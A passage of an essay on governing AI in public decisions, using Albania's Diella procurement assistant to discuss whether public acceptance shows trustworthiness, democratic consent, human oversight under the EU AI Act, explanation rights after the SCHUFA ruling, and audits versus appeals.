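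Rama is continuing the project. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make the state more accountable. In November, Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in another video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

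Rama announced in 2025 that Diella would award contracts, but none of these tasks includes that power. They may well save firms time, and an assistant that fetches documents needs much less justification than a minister. The government says people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. A firm that lost a contract would need that explanation to judge whether the procedure was fair.

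### Whether acceptance shows that a system deserves trust

Suppose that Diella did award contracts and that, after a few years, most Albanians accepted its decisions. A government could argue as follows:

1. People who live with a system learn from experience whether it works well.
2. If it worked badly, many of them would object or stop using it.
3. Most people accept it.
4. Therefore it probably works well and deserves their trust.

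Judging by results makes sense for a bakery, because customers can taste the bread and go elsewhere if they don't like it. People often can't do the same with an opaque AI. If a program wrongly refuses someone a benefit, she may never learn that it was wrong, and she has no other benefits office to go to.

People also accept AI decisions for reasons that have little to do with how good the decisions are, such as a belief that machines are neutral, awe of AI, or habit. Each of these can lead people to accept a bad system as easily as a good one.

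The experiments by Jones and colleagues with a helpful and an unhelpful chatbot, in which only some people learned whether they had been right, give an idea of how much acceptance reveals. Suppose an observer sees someone follow one of the two chatbots and initially thinks it equally likely to be either. From the percentage of the time that people followed each, the observer can work out how likely it is to be the good one:

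- With feedback, the chance that it is the good one is 67 ÷ (67 + 21) ≈ 76%.
- Without feedback, it is 38 ÷ (38 + 48) ≈ 44%.

Acceptance was good evidence of quality only when people could see their mistakes. Without that feedback, acceptance was weak evidence of lower quality. Most people who receive a score or a verdict get little such feedback.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, distinguish people's actual trust from a system's trustworthiness, and say that trust is justified only when the two match. Mistrust can also be misplaced, so a lack of public acceptance does not prove a system is bad. They also note that groups that have historically suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that reassure everyone else.

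Laux and colleagues criticise the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because it treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. Under the proposal, developers would mostly judge what was acceptable before putting the system on the market. Laux and colleagues think trustworthiness has to be established repeatedly, through checks and accountability that continue while people use the system. A system's accuracy can change after launch, for instance if a benefits office starts using it on a new group of claimants.

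### What democratic consent adds

One reply is that citizens' opinions matter for more than assessing how well a machine works. In a democracy, people are entitled to choose how public bodies decide, even if an expert would choose differently. Many countries keep juries without proof that they reach more accurate verdicts than judges. Citizens could likewise decide to let AI assess tax returns but not sentence criminals, and that choice would matter because they made it.

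A test can show how often a benefits program wrongly refuses people, but not how many wrongful refusals are worth a saving of €10 million. Elected representatives have a better claim to decide that than the program's developers. Laux and colleagues add that people often cannot avoid public services or choose whether those services use AI, so the state owes them a justification that a shop does not.

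Consent gives a public body the right to use an AI system, but it does not make the system accurate. Consent also counts for little if people were misinformed when they gave it. A patient has not really consented to an operation if her surgeon hid the risks. Citizens who approve a program because they assume it is unbiased are in a similar position, even if nobody lied to them.

Albania's parliament gave the Diella project some formal authority by approving a programme that included it. But members voted after less than half an hour of debate, and the government had not disclosed how the system would work or who would supervise it. Members could hardly have made an informed decision about its role in tenders.

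A majority's consent may also mean little to the people who bear most of the errors. If a program makes most of its mistakes about a small group, nearly everyone who votes on it will have had good experiences with it. Members of that group need rights they can use regardless of what the majority thinks.

### Human oversight in EU law

EU law gives people some rights of this kind. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

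The human oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The list of high-risk uses does not mention public tenders. The rule is narrower than DW's description, which says a human must review and sign off every algorithm that influences public administration. Albania is a candidate for EU membership and is not yet bound by the Act.

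These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

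In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They miss the algorithm's errors and overrule it when it is right. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and let the agency or the seller blame the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

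Article 14 answers part of this criticism by giving overseers the power to reverse a decision and making developers responsible for supporting them. Its treatment of automation bias is less convincing, because an official can know about the bias and still have it, just as people who know about an optical illusion still see it. She may also lack the time to resist it. If she has to review 150 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has three minutes for each.

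How well a human reviewer catches the system's errors probably depends on the kind of error. She can spot a mistyped income by comparing the screen with a payslip, or a missing hospital stay by reading a doctor's letter. But if the system predicts that a claimant will find work within six months, she can check that only against her own guess, which may be worse. Human oversight is therefore a reasonable safeguard against wrong or missing facts, but a weak one against bad predictions.

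Green proposes that institutions do more of the oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the task and provide evidence that any human oversight the agency relies on works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would combine a test of accuracy with a democratic decision, but an agency that wants the system may produce flattering evidence, so outsiders would need to be able to check it.

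### The right to an explanation

People need to know something about a decision before they can challenge it. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain its main elements and the role a high-risk system played. Laux and colleagues had complained that the 2021 proposal gave no defined role to people affected by AI decisions, and this right partly fills that gap. The right may be of little practical use before December 2027, because it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk.

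Europeans have rights under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually give their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. These rights come close to the first criterion of procedural justice, a chance to be heard.

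The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because a credit agency could say that it only calculated scores and the bank decided, while the bank could say that a clerk decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated it, because the method was a trade secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

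By this reasoning, if a clerk always refuses applicants who score below 600, the refusals are not human decisions. The ruling fits the evidence on deference because its test is how much the score influences the outcome, not whether a person was nominally in charge. It does not settle borderline cases, such as a bank whose clerks overrule the score one time in five.

In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The court said she was entitled to learn, concisely and intelligibly, which of her personal data the agency had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but just handing her a complex formula would not. If the agency claims part of the answer is a trade secret, it must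 show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

With an explanation of this kind, the bank would tell the woman with a score of 540 that a late payment lowered her score by 45 points and her short time at her current address lowered it by another 25. Without these deductions, she would have scored 610 and got the loan. She could then check the bank's facts, and if she never paid late, she could prove it with a bank statement. If the facts are right, she would know what would have to change.

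Such an explanation is more useful than a fluent justification, which in experiments made people more compliant without improving their decisions. She can learn from it how her score was calculated, but not whether the calculation is fair. The system may deduct 25 points from everyone who has lived at one address for only a short time, even if short stays predict poorly whether nurses on temporary contracts repay their loans. Someone has to look at many such nurses to find out.

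### Audits and appeals

Appeals correct individual decisions, and audits look for patterns across many of them. Suppose an agency's benefits program has refused 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If a fifth of those 1,000 appeal and three quarters of the appeals succeed, 150 people get their money and the other 850 don't. The agency may even conclude that the program is excellent, because it has had to change only 1.5% of its refusals.

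Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 400 refusals and finds that 40 were wrong. This directly helps only those 40 people, but it shows that the error rate is about 10%, give or take three percentage points. If most of the 40 had been in hospital, the agency can search for every other claimant who had been and reopen those cases. Appeals alone might never reveal this pattern, since ill people are less likely to appeal.

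A random sample can also miss the mistreatment of a small group. If the group makes up 2% of claimants, the auditor's sample of 400 will include only about eight of them, too few to estimate their error rate. She can use appeals to decide which groups to examine more closely. She also needs access to the agency's records and independence from the company that sells the program. An audit doesn't give claimants a hearing, so a claimant with a good reason to object still needs someone who will listen and can change the result.

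Both remedies depend on conditions outside the software. IntelliNews reports that Albanian prosecutors suspect someone of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatening to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen tenders run by the agency that built Diella. Rama had recommended technology partly because it does not fear reprisals, but the firms that might need to challenge its decisions could still fear them.
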